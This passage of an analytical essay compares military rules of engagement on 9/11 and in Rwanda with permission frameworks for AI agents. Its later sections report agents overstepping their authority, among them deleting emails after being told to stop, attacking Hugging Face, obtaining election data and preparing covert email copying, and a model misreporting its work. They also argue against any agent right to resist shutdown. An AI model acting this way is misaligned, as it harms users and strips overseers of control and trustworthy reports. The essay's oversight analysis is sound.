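| 9:34 | FAA headquarters learns that hijackers have taken United 93 |
| 9:36 | Controllers in Cleveland offer to call a nearby military base; the FAA's command center replies that people well above them must decide |
| 9:49 | The command center raises the question of fighters again; an official at headquarters answers that "everybody just left the room" |
| 10:03 | United 93 crashes in Pennsylvania after its passengers fight back |
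| 10:07 | The northeastern sector first hears of the hijacking |
| Just after 10:10 | The sector tells its pilots over Washington: "negative clearance to shoot" |
| 10:10–10:15 | Vice President Cheney, told that a hijacked plane is 80 miles away, authorizes fighters to engage it |
| 10:18–10:20 | President Bush confirms the authorization by phone |
| 10:31 | The authorization reaches the sector by instant message |
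| 10:39 | Cheney tells Defense Secretary Rumsfeld that the pilots have the order, which they don't |

The Commission estimated that United 93 would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23 if it had not crashed. The authority to shoot therefore reached the sector 8 to 18 minutes too late. NORAD officials insisted that they would have stopped the plane anyway. The Commission doubted this, with good reason, because the sector never found the plane on radar.

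Even at 10:31 the sector didn't pass the order on. Its commander said he was unaware of the order's ramifications, and two of his officers were unsure what the pilots should do with it. The condition for firing had also changed on the way. The White House had cleared fighters to engage aircraft if they could verify that someone had hijacked them, but the message to the sector let them shoot down aircraft that did not respond, which could include an airliner that only had a broken radio.

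The pilots, from Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, had orders only to "ID type and tail." Nobody had told them about the hijackings, and when their leader saw the Pentagon burning, he suspected Russian cruise missiles.

Another group of fighters flew under different instructions. A Secret Service agent relayed a White House request that the District of Columbia Air National Guard, at Andrews Air Force Base, protect the White House and take out any aircraft that threatened the Capitol. General David Wherley, the Guard wing's commander, translated this as "weapons free", which left the decision to shoot to the lead pilot, and gave that instruction to the pilots who took off from 10:42. The other group of American fighters over the city was forbidden to shoot. The Commission found no evidence that NORAD headquarters or the Pentagon's command center knew about the Andrews group that morning,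 and Bush and Cheney said they hadn't known either.

Several of the morning's reports were wrong, so withholding standing authority to shoot from the sector gave some protection against false alarms. The Langley fighters took off to find American 11, which had crashed more than half an hour earlier. Boston controllers suspected that Delta 1989 had been hijacked, but it had not been. At about 10:30 Cheney repeated the order to engage, this time against an aircraft a few miles from the White House that turned out to be a medical helicopter.

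Most of what people did without waiting for permission could be undone. Arnold could recall his fighters, and the roughly 4,500 aircraft that an FAA manager ordered to land could take off again. A better procedure could have delegated such steps openly and still reserved the decision to shoot, as long as someone able to make that decision was sure to be on the call.

### The UN force in Rwanda in 1994

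In October 1993 Brigadier General Roméo Dallaire, a Canadian, took command of a new UN force, with a planned strength of about 2,500, which was to help carry out a peace agreement between Rwanda's government and a rebel movement. On 23 November he sent a draft of his rules of engagement to UN headquarters in New York and asked for approval. He had no trouble reaching headquarters, but it never formally answered. Paragraph 17 of the draft warned of ethnically or politically motivated crimes, such as executions and attacks on refugees, that would "morally and legally require" the force to use all available means to stop them.

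An independent inquiry for the United Nations (1999) later titled one of its conclusions "Confusion over the rules of engagement." Human Rights Watch's *Ignoring Genocide* presents paragraph 17 as part of the rules in force, alongside another paragraph that directed peacekeepers to use armed force "when other lives are in mortal danger." Dallaire therefore had a respectable argument for acting. But a commander who treats silence as approval takes the blame alone if the operation goes wrong.

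Headquarters soon made clear how it wanted Dallaire to resolve doubts. On 11 January 1994 he reported that an informant who trained a militia had orders to register all the Tutsi in Kigali, the capital, and suspected that the purpose was to prepare for killing them. The informant offered to show the UN force a cache of at least 135 weapons. Dallaire meant to act within 36 hours and asked for guidance only on protecting the informant. According to the United Nations inquiry, headquarters forbade the whole operation as beyond the mandate and told him that the overriding consideration was to avoid anything that "might lead to the use of force and unanticipated repercussions."

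That was in effect an unusually clear statement of the higher commander's intent, and it gave every officer in the force a reason to read a doubtful rule narrowly. The inquiry didn't criticize headquarters for its view of the mandate, but it thought headquarters should have told the Security Council that the mandate was dangerously weak. It found no evidence that anyone had done so.

On the evening of 6 April someone shot down the plane carrying Rwanda's president, and the genocide began. The next morning the Prime Minister, Agathe Uwilingiyimana, fled over the wall of her residence to a UN compound. At 9:20 Dallaire phoned Iqbal Riza, a senior peacekeeping official in New York, and warned him that the force might have to fight to save her. Riza confirmed that the force was not to fire until fired upon. About 40 minutes later Rwandan soldiers entered the compound, searched it and shot her.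 Dallaire had referred the decision upward and received a clear answer in time, but the answer did not help her. A different answer might not have saved her either, because an armed escort never got through to her.

Rwandan soldiers also captured and killed ten Belgian peacekeepers that day. According to Human Rights Watch, some Belgian soldiers had come to believe that they were almost never allowed to fire, and some of them blamed the capture on that belief.

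Officials gave conflicting accounts of what the rules allowed. When Belgium asked for a broader reading, headquarters replied that the rules needed no change and that Dallaire could interpret them to suit the situation. Riza said much the same in a later interview, adding that "nobody would have blamed" peacekeepers who fired to save lives. But Kofi Annan, then head of UN peacekeeping, told the Belgian ambassador that the force could not use arms to save Belgians unless the peacekeepers themselves were under threat. Human Rights Watch considers Annan's reading unjustifiably restrictive, and the rule about other lives in danger supports that view. After three months of instructions to negotiate and avoid force, officers in Rwanda understandably concluded that the narrow reading from January still applied.

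Headquarters could loosen its instructions when governments wanted it to. On 9 April it told Dallaire he could use his discretion to exceed his mandate if this was essential for evacuating foreigners, though he still couldn't take part in combat except in self-defense.

The force was also critically short of ammunition, and often only one or two of its armored vehicles worked. Dallaire told a Belgian Senate inquiry that he had no troops capable of rescuing the ten Belgians. The UN inquiry nevertheless thought that 2,500 peacekeepers should have been able to stop or at least limit massacres of this kind. Events at a school in Kigali give that view some support. About 2,000 people took shelter there with Belgian troops while militiamen and soldiers waited outside. When the Belgians left on 11 April, the men outside massacred many of those left behind.

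### Authority that came late and authority without support

On 11 September, Cheney decided almost as soon as his aide asked him, but the order never reached the pilots under NORAD's control. In Rwanda, messages traveled quickly, but nobody above Dallaire would support the broad reading of his rules. A better procedure could have fixed much of the American problem, but better drafting would have helped less in Rwanda, because even with paragraph 17 formally approved, Dallaire would have had the same shortage of ammunition and the same wary headquarters. Ingvar Carlsson, who led the UN inquiry, told the Security Council in April 2000 that the lack of political will to act was the most dangerous obstacle to the UN's work for peace (United Nations press release, 2000).

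Haiti in 1994 fell somewhere in between, since Washington let its troops step in only after the police had killed a man.

### Writing rules that extend to new cases

A rule that states its purpose covers more situations than a bare instruction. If the Langley pilots had known that they were there to stop hijacked airliners from hitting buildings, they would at least have been looking for the right thing. Paragraph 17 had the same advantage. Dallaire wrote it months before the genocide, and it described what was coming better than the force's mandate did. It failed because headquarters gave higher priority to another purpose, avoiding the use of force. Drafters with two purposes should therefore say which one takes priority. But a commander can use a broad purpose to justify firing at people his superiors would have left alone.

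The rule should also name who decides, and who takes over if that person can't be reached. The FAA's procedure named a hijack coordinator, but nobody at headquarters made the decision as United 93 headed for Washington. Suppose a sector commander has a 70 percent chance of reaching any one official within five minutes. If his list has three officials who can each decide alone, his chance of reaching at least one in that time is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97 percent. This assumes the officials are unreachable for unrelated reasons. On 11 September, Rumsfeld was in the Pentagon's parking lot helping with the rescue, and Bush's line to the White House shelter kept cutting out, so the list should include someone far from the likely target.

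Finally, the rules need to state what a commander may do if nobody answers his request for authority. The standing rules do this for Americans in danger at sea, whom a commander may defend on his own authority in an emergency. For an airliner, the fallback might be to intercept it and try to turn it away, but not to shoot. Either a permissive or a restrictive fallback is better than leaving the commander to guess, though a permissive one gives him an incentive to claim that he could not reach his superiors. Written requests need a fallback as well. If the UN had treated draft rules as approved unless headquarters objected within two weeks, paragraph 17 would have taken effect on 7 December 1993 unless headquarters had openly rejected it. If it had been rejected, Dallaire would have known four months before the killing started that he could not rely on it.

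### Testing rules on cases they omit

A military could test whether explaining the purpose of its rules helps officers by giving them cases the rules don't cover. Half would get the rules alone, and half would also get the reasons for them. Beforehand, the commander who approved the rules would write down what he would want done in each case and seal his answers. With about 90 officers in each group, each deciding one case, the test would have a good chance of detecting an increase from 50 to 70 percent in the share who matched his answers. Some cases should call for holding fire, because otherwise the test would reward officers for being bold. Several senior commanders should also seal their own answers separately. If they disagree, the policy itself is unsettled, and rewording the rules won't fix that.

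In a second exercise, the organizers would cut the usual phone lines without warning, issue an order at the top of the chain of command, and time how long it took to reach a pilot. The pilot would then repeat the condition for firing, and the organizers would compare it with the original. This comparison would have caught the change in the condition from aircraft that pilots could verify as hijacked to aircraft that did not respond.

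The guards whom the UN force posted at the homes of threatened politicians in Kigali all served under the same rules but behaved differently on 7 April. At one house, according to the family, the guards fled to a neighboring property. At another, a judge's wife said, the guards stood talking to the soldiers who had come for her husband, with their weapons lying on a table. At a third, the guards hid a former foreign minister and his family under a tarpaulin in a truck and drove them to the school. If records or survivors could show what each group's officers had told them to do in such a case, historians could see how much of the difference came from those instructions.

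## The case for authorizing AI agent actions by class

Officers who write rules of engagement decide in advance what people they can't supervise directly may do. Companies that use AI agents have a similar problem. An AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan a task and tools, such as a web browser, a payment system or a command line, to carry it out. An agent that books travel can search for flights, hold a fare and, with its owner's permission, buy the ticket.

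The simplest safeguard is to have a person approve every step. Suppose a programmer's coding agent makes 300 requests a day, and reading each one properly takes 30 seconds. Reading them all would take two and a half hours. If nearly all of them are harmless, he will probably start clicking "approve" without looking, and the reviews will then interrupt him without protecting anyone. He could instead approve everything in advance, which would save time but leave nobody to stop the agent from deleting a customer database.

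The alternative is to authorize actions by class. The owner describes a kind of action, such as editing files in one project folder, and permits it in advance. If such classes cover 285 of the 300 requests, the other 15 take less than eight minutes to read. The programmer also has a better reason to read them, because each one is unusual.

A captain needs standing authority mainly because he has no time to ask for permission. Most of an AI agent's requests could wait an hour, but there are too many for its owner to review each one. The owner can therefore reserve more kinds of decisions than the Secretary of Defense can, as long as each kind comes up rarely.

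A company can also test its rules more easily than a navy can. It can run a proposed permission against last month's recorded requests and see which would have gone through without review. Companies already authorize actions by class when they give employees spending limits. Armesto and Kolb (2026) point out in *Toward a Science of Intent* that institutions commonly delegate authority by approving rules rather than every individual action.

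### Translating the standing rules

Most parts of the SROE have a plausible counterpart for agents.

| Part of the SROE | Counterpart for an agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standing permissions | Action classes that need no further approval | Edit files in one project folder |
| Triggers (hostile act and hostile intent) | A condition that unlocks an action class | Disconnect a computer that shows signs of a break-in |
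| Reserved measures | Actions that a named person must approve | Delete data |
| Referring upward | A pause and a request to someone who can decide | Ask about a fare above the limit |
| Notification | A report to the owner after the fact | Record the action and the rule that allowed it |
| Versioned changes | A version number that the system checks before each action | Reject an approval given under an old limit |

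Software may be better than an army at keeping everyone on the current rules. The Department of Defense instruction includes a list of effective pages, so that readers can check whether their copy is current, and a form for recording each change and who entered it. Both work only if someone looks at them. A permission system can check the version every time an agent acts, so no agent has to work from outdated rules.

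The default is harder to carry over to AI agents. The SROE permit actions by default, while most proposals for agents forbid them by default. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes denying any consequential action that the agent's standing authority doesn't explicitly permit. The US military also chose to forbid by default for troops at home, and one of its reasons applies to AI agents too, since most of the people an agent affects are customers and colleagues rather than enemies.

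But nobody can list everything an agent might usefully do, which is the usual argument for the permissive default. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, accept that point and would limit which resources an agent can reach instead of listing its operations. For example, an agent might be allowed to edit proposals but not budgets. This seems a good compromise, because the agent can choose its methods within the limits, much as a captain on patrol chooses his tactics.

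Ibrahim and Li also treat each delegation as a contract with conditions, such as an expiry time. When an agent passes part of a job to another agent, the permissions have to narrow, much as each military headquarters has to stay within the rules set by the headquarters above it.

### Four conditions and a rising threshold

Armesto and Kolb call the set of actions an agent may take without asking its delegation envelope. An action belongs in the envelope only if four predicates, or true-or-false conditions, all hold:

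- Semantic: the action is what the user asked for.
- Evidentiary: it rests on sources that are current and allowed.
- Procedural: the agent is using a permitted method.
- Institutional: the agent has the authority to do it.

Their example is the request "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting." The agent has to know the new meeting time and use seat and fare data less than 15 minutes old. It may hold a fare on a domestic flight in the same cabin if the new ticket costs at most $200 more. It must get approval before buying a ticket or changing an international trip. A cheap, convenient flight fails the test if it breaks the company's current travel policy, however well the agent searched.

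An agent usually can't be certain that all four conditions hold, so Armesto and Kolb also give a version with probabilities. The agent may take action *a* if

Pr(all four conditions hold for *a*) ≥ α(R(*a*)),

where R(*a*) is the severity of the action and α is the required confidence, which never falls as severity rises.

Suppose the agent is 95 percent sure of each condition and the four are independent. It is then only 81 percent sure of all four. That might be enough to hold a fare, which it can release later. If buying the ticket requires 99 percent, the agent needs to be about 99.75 percent sure of each condition. (These thresholds are invented, and Armesto and Kolb don't propose any.)

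Unlike a captain, software has time to apply such a threshold, but the formula is only as reliable as its probabilities. If those probabilities come from the agent's own model and the model is overconfident, the agent will authorize its own actions too often.

Armesto and Kolb also point out that steps that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. A company may let the same person draft some payments and approve others, but forbid anyone to do both for one payment. Similarly, a coding agent that may edit a project's tests and also run them without asking can run almost any code by writing it into a test. Someone who reviewed the two permissions separately could easily miss this.

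Nobody has tested the framework yet, and both its creators are executives at a software company that builds related tools. The measurements they propose are sensible, and include how often an agent takes unauthorized actions without asking and how often it asks unnecessarily. A fair test needs both, because an agent that asks about everything would score perfectly on the first.

### Levels of authority

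Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), in *AI-GRACE*, sort authority into five levels according to how much a person still does:

- Level 0, Assist: the agent finds and summarizes information.
- Level 1, Recommend: it gives advice, and a person decides and acts.
- Level 2, Act with Approval: it acts, but a person approves each consequential action.
- Level 3, Bounded Autonomous: it carries out a defined class of actions without individual approval, and asks at set limits.
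- Level 4, High-Authority Autonomous: it coordinates broader tasks under supervision.

Authorization by class starts at level 3. In one example, a fictional bank stops at level 2 for payments. When a client tells the assistant, "Explain my electricity bill and help me pay it," the assistant can read the account and prepare the payment without asking, but the client has to approve the payment. That approval covers only the exact payee, amount, currency and date shown in the bank's own interface. If any of these changes afterward, the client has to approve the payment again.

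Cuneo and colleagues treat the level as a summary and put the details in a separate document, the Agent Operating Envelope. This is wise, because a single number for the whole assistant would hide the difference between reading a balance and moving money. Unlike the SROE's numbering, the levels also don't show who has to approve an action. An officer who sees measure 110 knows he needs the combatant commander's approval, but the approver for "level 2" could be the client, a clerk or the head of payments.

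AI-GRACE, like the SROE, makes rules easier to tighten than to loosen. The organization can narrow or suspend an agent's activity as a protective step, but expanding it takes a new decision. Cuneo and colleagues have not tested whether AI-GRACE leads to better decisions.

### An $8,000 order

An agent can have authority for a class of actions and still lack permission for a particular one. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent with standing permission to place orders of up to $10,000 each. The agent proposes an $8,000 order, but the firm's policy also requires a compliance clearance for this order, and nobody has given it yet. The system therefore returns "Hold", and the agent has to wait.

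If the clearance arrives, the answer can change to "Permit". If someone then withdraws the clearance while the order is still queued, the answer becomes "Deny", even though the agent's limit is still $10,000. A fourth answer, "Escalate", sends the request to someone with the authority to decide.

Keeping the two questions separate lets the firm stop one doubtful order without cutting the agent's limit for all the others. It also keeps the clearance of one order from becoming a reason to raise the limit. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) applies the same principle to refunds. An agent may have authority to issue refunds up to a certain amount, but a particular refund may still need a manager's review. In the paper's system, three sets of rules each produce a verdict of permit, review or deny, and the strictest verdict applies. A manager's approval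 satisfies the review but can't raise the agent's limit.

An approval can also become outdated before the order goes out. Suppose the system approves an order under version 41 of the agent's authority, and then the market becomes far more volatile than it was when the firm tested the agent. The system lowers the agent's limit and moves to version 42. The order still carries the number 41, so the last checkpoint rejects it before it reaches the broker, and the agent has to apply again.

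Under the 2005 edition of the SROE, by contrast, mission rules that the Secretary had already approved stayed in effect unless someone said otherwise. That was reasonable for troops, since canceling their rules overnight could have left them with none in the middle of an operation. A trading agent can usually reapply within seconds. But stopping an agent halfway through a job can also do damage, for instance after it has withdrawn money from one account but before it has deposited it in another.

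Shajari tested the design only in simulated trading, where it rejected orders approved under an outdated version. The prototype doesn't yet include the example's check for whether someone has withdrawn clearance for a single order.

### What developers do now

AI developers already publish rules of this kind. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and tells models to limit the damage from mistakes by controlling side effects and staying within bounds. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, explains that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the real world. This is close to the SROE's permissive approach to tactics.

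The Model Spec also has a section on the scope of autonomy, which calls for the user and the agent to agree on which subgoals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the agent should stop to ask. The agreement should include a time or condition that ends the work unless the user renews it. OpenAI's rule is stricter here than the SROE, which have no expiry date.

Unit self-defense has no obvious counterpart for AI agents, because an agent has no crew to protect. The closest thing is probably a set of user protections in the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026. Businesses that build products on Claude may restrict what it does for their users, but may not turn it against them. For example, whatever the business's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere, and should give basic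 safety information when someone's life is at risk. As with unit self-defense, people lower down can't remove these protections by adding restrictions, although the protections are for the user rather than the agent.

Both documents work mainly by shaping how a model behaves, much as training shapes a soldier's conduct. Coding agents add controls that don't depend on the model's judgment. In Anthropic's Claude Code, users can specify which actions the agent may take, which it must ask about and which are prohibited, and a prohibition overrides a permission. OpenAI's Codex combines approval settings with a sandbox, which limits the files the agent can change and its access to the internet. These limits matter because agents sometimes misjudge or exceed their authority.

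A sandbox can also reduce the number of requests. Anthropic said in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84 percent in its own use. That figure doesn't show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. Both products also let users turn off the prompts, so anyone who tires of them can still give blanket approval.

### Weapons that apply preset rules

Militaries have already let machines carry out preset engagement rules. The crew of a ship with the Aegis system can specify in advance which tracks the system should engage, based on features such as speed, height and distance, and choose how much it does without further approval. (The Vincennes had Aegis, but Captain Rogers gave the order to fire himself.) The Army's Patriot air defense missiles also have an automatic mode. The case for using that mode is strong against ballistic missiles, which may leave a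 crew only seconds to respond.

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. One was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait in March, and both crew members were killed. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the aircraft's identification signal wasn't working. A person, who had about a minute to decide, chose to fire. The British inquiry found that the criteria for this class of missile were too broad, because they covered weapons from around the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have.

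Human approval didn't save the Tornado, because the crew giving it had little information beyond the machine's label. Someone who approves a coding agent's request after reading only the agent's summary is in much the same position. The fictional bank addresses this well by showing the client the payee and the amount in its own interface, rather than relying on the assistant's description.

On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who later worked on Pentagon policy for autonomous weapons, describes the incident in *Army of None*. The system had shown an incoming ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order anyone to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

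Each setting was allowed on its own, but together they amounted to an order to fire that nobody had given. A company could look for similar combinations by giving a test agent all its permissions at once in a copy of the company's systems, then paying someone to try to make it do something that no single permission allows.

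## Where the comparison with AI agents fails

The SROE begin with self-defense, but a company writing permissions for an AI agent should above all leave self-defense out, because the people most likely to interfere with the agent are the ones responsible for it.

### No right of self-defense

If an agent had a right to protect itself, the usual "threats" would be a revoked password, a corrected instruction or a shutdown. The SROE also count force used to impede the mission as a hostile act, so an agent with a similar rule might work around anyone who tried to stop its task. This is an inference from the military rules, since nobody seems to have given an agent such a right.

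An agent can be hard to stop even if it has no drive to protect itself. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a blog post, describes how Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent in February 2026 to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. The routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was much bigger, and the instruction to wait apparently dropped out of the model's working memory. The agent started deleting emails and kept going when she used her phone to tell it to stop, so she had to run to her computer. Nothing in this account suggests that the agent was protecting itself.

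The best reply is that some agents do need protection. An agent that guards a company's network is useless if an intruder can switch it off. But the company can treat that protection as part of the agent's mission, which it can narrow or withdraw, and keep an off switch that the agent has no say over. OpenAI has built a similar control for its research systems. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI's Control Room can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The control is built into the systems that run the models, so it works even if a project has no off switch of its own.

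The nearest safe counterpart to unit self-defense is a permission to stop, report or ask that no instruction can remove. A manager could narrow the agent's task freely, but couldn't order it to continue when it had reason to think something was wrong. Mint's *If AI is getting harder to control* describes a test in which an unreleased Anthropic model halted an attack after recognizing that its target was a real organization and not a simulation. Anthropic called this a positive sign but said it needed more testing. A rule that agents must always finish their tasks would have discouraged the model from stopping, which was the one good decision in that episode.

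Such a permission should also limit "report" to telling a named person inside the company, because a message to an outsider is an action with its own consequences. In July 2026, another Anthropic model, told to make up and perform example tasks on random web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide.

### Judgment where the rules run out

The SROE rely on trained officers to handle cases that no rule covers. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether language models can do something similar. It has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model chooses whether to act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse.

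Most of the scenarios come in matched pairs that differ in one feature: whether the user asked for the action, whether it can be undone, how much harm a mistake would do, or who will see the result. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files. Moving a thumbnail to the trash, where it stays for 30 days, is a reasonable way to do that, but deleting it permanently is a bigger step.

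Three computer science students independently labeled every scenario. Pochampally compared their majority answers with those of ten models, each tested five times per scenario. In a second study, the models had to carry out 48 of the scenarios with simulated tools, without seeing the proposed action first. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Agrees with the students | Acts when they would not | Holds back when they would act | Asks permission when judging | Asks the user when acting |
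|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73.4 | 20.2 | 29.0 | 47.5 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 71.9 | 25.3 | 23.5 | 40.0 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.7 | 36.5 | 20.0 | 32.5 | 20.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.5 | 40.3 | 20.9 | 23.3 | 16.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.4 | 43.8 | 22.0 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0 | 41.5 | 22.3 | 24.6 | 14.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 58.7 | 38.5 | 26.7 | 23.4 | 5.7 |
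| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.1 | 54.8 | 19.4 | 19.2 | 15.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54.5 | 55.3 | 23.5 | 15.8 | 4.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.6 | 58.8 | 25.8 | 10.0 | 0.4 |

A model that always asked for permission would have agreed with the students 47.7 percent of the time, and the weakest model did only slightly better. The models differed mainly in how often they acted when the students would have held back. In most office work, this is a worse error than asking an unnecessary question, which usually takes a minute of the owner's time. Holding back is more dangerous for a captain, who may lose his ship if he doesn't fire on a real attacker.

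High agreement with the students doesn't show good judgment either. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a simple keyword rule that agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did. But the rule's answer changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs, while the models responded in the expected direction in 46 to 71 percent of them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which had the highest agreement, did not become less likely to act in any of the 12 pairs that raised the stakes. Rewording the question also changed how often a model acted, by up to 52.5 percentage points.

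The last two columns show that every model checked with the user less often when it had to do the task itself than when it was judging someone else's proposal. The two settings differed in several ways, so Pochampally can't say what caused the drop, but a company that tested its agent only on hypothetical cases would probably overestimate how careful the agent is.

People disagree about these cases too. The students were unanimous on only 79 of the 156 scenarios, and each agreed with the other two on 74 to 80 percent, only slightly better than the best model. Officers with years of training have also misread situations badly, as on the Vincennes. This is a fair defense of the comparison against anyone who expects perfection, but it is a weaker answer to the gap between judging and acting, because a navy can at least watch an officer in exercises for years before it gives him a ship.

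Written rules produced much better results. When an explicit policy determined the correct decision, the three models Pochampally tested got 97 to 100 percent right, and all six errors were unnecessary questions. The cases were artificial or came from a retail benchmark, so models would probably make more mistakes with real policies. Still, the results suggest that companies should rely on explicit rules more than the SROE do, and tell agents to ask when no rule covers a case, as military rules sometimes do.

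The person who answers has to read the question, because a plain "yes" doesn't always lead the agent to go ahead. In a follow-up, the agent went ahead after 117 of 120 simple requests for permission, but only a third of the time when it had asked about timing.

### Obedience without discipline

A soldier who exceeds his authority can face a court-martial, as Specialist Mowris did in Somalia. An agent has no career or freedom to lose, so the threat of punishment can't keep it within its orders. Researchers have now measured how often agents stray from their orders.

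In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 test tasks from 44 documented cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions. They ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. The test system didn't block the forbidden action, and agents could ask a simulated user questions. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of runs, with rates from 10.5 to 26.6 percent depending on the model and setup.

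Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for everyday use, because they built the tasks from known failures and ordinary errands give an agent less reason to overstep. But they counted only the forbidden actions they had listed for each task, so they will have missed others.

More reasoning made almost no difference to the overall rate of violations. Agents that asked the user a question before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for the rest. Asking may have prevented some violations, but agents may also ask more often when the limit is easy to notice.

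Real incidents in 2026 followed a similar pattern, with agents doing more than anyone had authorized in order to finish a task. In July a group of OpenAI agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Others later got into US government websites and an Australian health database. In October Anthropic said that a Claude agent working on an internal statistics project had obtained vote totals from Georgia without being asked to, but hadn't altered any election data. Another Anthropic model, told to fill out a practice government form, submitted the real one when the practice version wasn't available.

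Agents can also prepare an unauthorized action and then not take it. OpenAI disclosed in November that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient but never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI suspected that training the model to resist manipulation had contributed, but wasn't sure.

These cases show that agents can exceed their authority in serious ways, but they don't show how often this happens, because nobody has published the number of tasks that went well. Many of the cases also involved experimental models, tested with more freedom than a company would give an agent that handles its refunds.

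OpenAI considered the problem serious enough to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, before its planned October release. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation." In some tests, the model also described its actions inaccurately.

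Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's assessment that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. An owner who relies on the agent's reports could therefore miss some of its failures.

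The best reply to the objection about discipline is that an agent doesn't need a conscience or a fear of prison if it can't perform the forbidden action at all. A soldier with a rifle can always fire it, whereas an agent without the password to the payroll system can't change anyone's salary unless it finds a way around that safeguard. Cuneo and colleagues recommend that, wherever they can, companies enforce important prohibitions in ways that don't depend on how the agent interprets them. The Hugging Face attack shows that capable agents do sometimes get around safeguards, so a company needs more than one.

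People and companies can also be held accountable for what an agent does. Evgeny Zaretskov, a security executive quoted in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, argues that a company remains accountable because it chose the system and decided what authority to give it. California has tested a version of this idea against a developer in its lawsuit against OpenAI, which alleges 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court could make the company more careful, and the company could then retrain or withdraw the model. This is slower than a sergeant correcting a private, but it affects every copy of the model.

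### Many copies of one mistake

Different soldiers make different mistakes, which limits the damage. A company may run a thousand copies of the same agent, and if one misreads a new kind of request, the others may misread it the same way.

Suppose 1,000 clerks each have a 1 percent chance of deleting the wrong records when they meet a new kind of file. On average ten will make the mistake, and practically never more than fifty. If 1,000 identical agents replace the clerks and all respond alike, the average is still ten mistakes per new kind of file, but there is a 99 percent chance of none and a 1 percent chance of a thousand. If a new kind of file arrives every week, the chance of at least one mass deletion within a year is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41 percent.

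These numbers are invented, and real copies don't always respond alike. In Pochampally's study, models gave the same answer all five times in anywhere from 53 percent of scenarios (Qwen 3.6 27B) to 94 percent (Claude Opus 4.8). Consistency is usually good, but it makes a model's mistakes more likely to repeat across every copy. Having a second model check the first would help most if the two made different mistakes, and a company would have to test whether they do.

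Small permitted actions can also add up to a result nobody would have permitted. Suppose each of 200 agents may issue refunds of up to $50 without asking, and all of them start accepting the same false claim. If each pays 30 refunds of $50 before anyone notices, the company loses $300,000, although every refund was within the limit. Armesto and Kolb would therefore also set limits on sequences of actions, including one on cumulative risk.

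A shared limit is a good reply to this objection. If the agents together could refund only $5,000 an hour without review, they would have to stop after 100 refunds. Software can keep this running total far more easily than an army can add up what its platoons are doing. But the company has to decide beforehand what to count, and a limit on refunds wouldn't stop the same agents from closing customers' accounts.

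### A different default and a different trigger

AI agents usually may not take an action unless their permissions list it. The American military's domestic rules have the same default, whereas the SROE allow actions they don't mention. A company that copied the SROE's default would need to list every dangerous action in advance, and the 2026 cases suggest that agents find ones nobody listed. The stricter default will block some useful actions, but the agent can usually ask for permission and get an answer after a short wait.

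The triggers differ more. A captain tries to work out what another person is about to do, often with little evidence and a minute to decide. An agent's owner mostly needs to know how much harm an action could do and whether anyone could reverse it, and can often settle this in advance. Permanent deletion, for example, is irreversible whatever the agent or anyone else intends, so a rule about it doesn't require judging intent. This difference favors agents, although that conclusion comes from comparing the rules, not from testing which trigger works better.

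The rule has to depend on whether anyone requested the action, as well as on harm and reversibility. If an agent archives a user's old emails without permission, it does little harm and she can move them back, but she may reasonably stop trusting it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, more than a third of the runs in which agents overstepped came from tasks where the forbidden action did no direct harm.

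Pochampally's results suggest that models' judgments reflect this in principle. Every model was 78 to 100 percentage points less likely to approve the action when the user had not requested it. By contrast, a majority of the students still approved the action in 8 of the 12 cases where nobody had requested it. Making the action irreversible reduced the models' approval by less, 17 to 63 points, but those figures are rough because many of the pairs about stakes and reversibility also changed something else.

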